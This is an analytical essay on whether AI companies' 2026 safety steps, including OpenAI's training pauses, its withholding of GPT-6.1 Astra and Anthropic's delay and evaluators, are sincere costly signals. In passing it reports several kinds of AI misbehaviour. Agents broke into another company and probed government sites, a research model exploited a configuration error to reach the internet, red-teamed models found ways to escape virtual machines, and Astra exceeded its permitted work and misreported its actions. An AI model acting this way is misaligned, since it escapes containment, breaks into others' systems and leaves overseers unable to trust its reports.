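OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

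The pause was only partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays" from its new security work but did not say how much the work cost. Its most specific figure was for monitoring, which takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. This expense lasts as long as the monitoring does, so it could eventually exceed the cost of the two-week pause.

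An insincere company might also have paused after its agents broke into another business, because a second break-in could bring lawsuits and a much stricter law. The timing is stronger evidence that OpenAI was sincere. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI therefore gave up development time without waiting for its closest rival to do the same, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

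Outsiders could do little to check OpenAI's explanation. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, collected internet users' doubts. Some asked what evidence outsiders would see that OpenAI had secured its systems. Others wondered whether AI companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had simply gone badly.

Liu also reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth at the time. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. This can support either interpretation, because a company under pressure to grow gives up more by pausing but also has more reason to want a respectable explanation for falling behind.

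The second pause began in late September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, says OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a more immediate cause: a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September.

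OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision to OpenAI. By 23 October it had resumed, this time barring internet access during its most advanced training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, describes using the company's strongest models to attack the new barriers. Among other things, the models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to contain them. Publishing such weaknesses is more informative than announcing that the barriers are strong, though OpenAI still chose what to publish.

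How much OpenAI lost from the second pause also depends on what it did with its chips. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. If it used chips from the paused training to serve customers, it recovered some of the loss. Figures on how it used its chips in October would show whether it did.

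### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the work it was permitted to do and one of whether it reported its actions properly.

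OpenAI did lose something by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for an upgrade.

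The faults also made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions, so a company that cared only about sales might have held it back too. Holding back a model over a fault customers would never notice would be a clearer sign of sincerity. The announcement also came a day before AI executives met President Trump, when looking responsible was unusually useful.

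### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic's delay differs from OpenAI's pauses because the company did not link it to an accident. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic acted "proactively", and reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An insincere company would have had less reason to slow down without a new break-in to respond to.

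The delay came at a convenient time, when Anthropic had new money and could afford to wait. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company's shares had begun trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised a record $81 billion. But Amodei announced the delay 11 days later, so the announcement could not have helped Anthropic sell the shares at a higher price.

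A rough estimate gives an idea of the cost. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Liu. If the next model would add 20% to sales and arrives six weeks late, Anthropic loses

$65 billion × 0.20 × 6 ÷ 52 = $1.5 billion

That is a large sum, though less than 2% of what the share sale raised. The true cost could be much higher if a rival uses the six weeks to win customers permanently, or lower if the training run benefits from research done in the meantime. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that existing Claude models stay on sale.

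Rojas also reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models' capabilities to safety projects. A hundred people working for six weeks do nearly 12 years of one person's work. If they stay on those projects after January, the move could be a bigger sacrifice than the delay. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would halt general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The halt may cost even more, because it affects what the company can sell.

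The delay probably does little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project, using its own model of AI progress, estimated that the 42-day delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of its length. The project assumed that Anthropic would postpone one large training run but continue its other research. If researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, a run that starts in January can make up much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

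The 14-day wait sounds less impressive but could matter more. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, describes it as a waiting period before Anthropic uses a new model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that if the wait applied throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by a median of about four weeks, though the ranges are very wide. The effect is larger because the wait recurs with each new model. Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

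These estimates measure how useful an action is, not whether the company is sincere. A company can lose a lot of money on a delay that changes almost nothing, or adopt a cheap rule that helps a great deal. Amodei also said the purpose of the six weeks was to improve security and alignment, so a fair assessment would consider what those 100 employees achieve as well as when dangerous capabilities arrive.

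A signal can also fail because of its audience. On the night of Amodei's September essay, Sacks wrote a post, quoted by Berkowitz, challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. If they did not, he wrote, people would know their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture". OpenAI paused training within two weeks and Anthropic later delayed its run, but Sacks still called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. He may have thought the steps were too small, or he may have objected to the plan's costs for small companies, whatever its motive.

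### What evaluators add

Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a different kind of signal from a delay, because giving them access automatically harms a company more if it has more to hide.

Suppose that hosting evaluators costs any company 3 in staff time. A careful company has nothing embarrassing for them to find, so it pays 3 and gains 10 by being believed. A careless company has failures that would cost it 12 if they became public. If evaluators can publish freely and have an 80% chance of exposing the failures, its expected cost is

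3 + 0.8 × 12 = 12.6

This is more than 10, so the careless company keeps evaluators out. But if the company can edit their reports or end their access, the chance of exposure might fall to 20%. The expected cost would then be 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.4, so the careless company would invite them in too.

Karpf's objection that Anthropic pays the evaluators and can dismiss them is therefore also an objection to the signal. Anthropic could answer much of it by publishing the terms of access, including whether evaluators can report a problem without its consent and what happens if it ends the arrangement early. Good evaluators could also help check Anthropic's other promises by confirming when the delayed run starts and whether researchers respect the 14-day wait.

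### People who resign to warn

Employees can also make their warnings more credible by giving something up. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Someone who thought the danger was exaggerated would have little reason to give up a well-paid job over it. By comparison, the employees who signed the July letter on pacing risked little, because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

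How much someone sacrifices by leaving depends on the terms. Technology companies pay employees partly in shares, which the employees earn over several years. Someone who resigns usually keeps the shares already earned and loses the rest. A researcher who left Anthropic two months before its shares began trading could therefore have given up a great deal or still have become rich.

Daniel Kokotajlo's case is clearer. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back, but his refusal was still a costly signal because he expected to lose them when he made it. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, the group that estimated the effect of Anthropic's delay.

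A resignation is good evidence of what someone believes, but it doesn't show that the belief is correct. Resignations can also reduce opposition to risky decisions inside the company, because if the most worried employees leave, those who remain are less worried on average.

Resignations may have contributed to OpenAI's interest in slowing down. Siddiqui links that interest to viral warnings by former researchers, departures, and the disclosures about agents escaping their test environments. All three came within a few weeks, so nobody can separate their effects.

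### When talk comes before action

A warning can be useful even if it was a poor signal at the time. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that companies can improve by announcing ideals they do not yet live up to. The announcement gives employees something to work towards and critics a standard to cite. If the public condemned every gap between words and conduct, companies might promise less.

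*Aspirational talk* looks the same as decoupling on any single day, since both involve a gap between what a company says and what it does. Over time, the gap shrinks only with aspirational talk.

OpenAI offers a possible example. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted this on 9 September, and OpenAI's second pause began less than three weeks later. Altman had justified the August pause by citing the company's earlier statements as a standard it now had to meet, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety.

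But security failures preceded both pauses and are a simpler explanation. The earlier statements may have made a pause easier for OpenAI's leaders to justify, or harder to refuse, but the company had made such statements for years without pausing. Anthropic's delay is a better example of statements leading to action, because Amodei called for pacing in September and the company slowed down that autumn without a new incident. However, its models had entered outside systems earlier in the year, which could have been enough reason to slow down.

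OpenAI provided a clearer test on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, where it wrote that it should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would be *safety cases*, structured arguments from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

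OpenAI resumed training less than four weeks later. Its October account of the new barriers deals mainly with containment, which is only part of the guidelines. Employees, journalists and the auditors it has agreed to hire can now ask for the documents on the rest. If OpenAI produces them for each new run, it will have turned its aspiration into a practice. Decoupling will be the better explanation if OpenAI still describes safety cases as an ideal after several more runs.

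Courts are less likely to enforce an aspiration than a specific statement, because a judge can't easily decide whether a company has moved far enough towards an ideal. California's law forbids large developers from making false statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A company that writes an aspiration into its framework therefore takes a greater legal risk, which makes the statement more credible.

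### Whether good practices spread

Amodei applies this argument to a whole industry and calls it the *race to the top*. He argues that a company shows by example that responsible practices are possible, and that competition for recruits, customers and good press leads others to copy them. He doesn't name the practices that recruits passed on to rival companies, so the best test is to look for practices whose dates are public.

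Safety frameworks fit the claim best. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By December 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with frameworks. Competition was not the only reason the practice spread. The British government asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and the Seoul commitments later required frameworks from everyone who signed. METR's researchers had also promoted the idea to several companies.

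The evidence on evaluators is more recent and weaker. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on 12 September 2026. Seventeen days later, Anthropic and five other companies signed a White House accord that calls for independent auditors or evaluators. But the accord doesn't require the employee-like access that Anthropic promised, and the signatories were also under pressure from the summer's incidents and the president.

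OpenAI stopped some training in August, while Anthropic maintained that it had no need to. Anthropic delayed its own run three months later. Amodei's account might suggest the opposite order. If one company influenced the other, OpenAI set the example, though it warns less consistently than Anthropic.

Competition can spread lower standards in the same way, although Amodei expects it to raise them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made its promise to pause depend partly on competitors. Both changes responded to competition, but nobody has shown that Anthropic copied OpenAI, and Anthropic gave its own reasons.

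The practices that spread most widely were easy to adopt and easy to see. A recruit comparing two job offers can find out in minutes whether each company has a safety framework, but can't easily tell how strict it is or whether managers would follow it if that meant delaying a launch. Competition for recruits therefore gives companies more reason to have a framework than to make it demanding. Reports by independent evaluators could change this by letting recruits compare how companies behave.

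Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages rivals to build superintelligence sooner as well as to adopt better safety practices, and he considers even its own practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei defends being in front by arguing that a leader has more power to raise other companies' standards. In a footnote he adds that a company that isn't in front can still do this to some extent. If so, his argument depends only on the extra influence that Anthropic gains by being in front. Anthropic could estimate this by comparing how quickly rivals copied its practices when it was behind OpenAI and after it had caught up.
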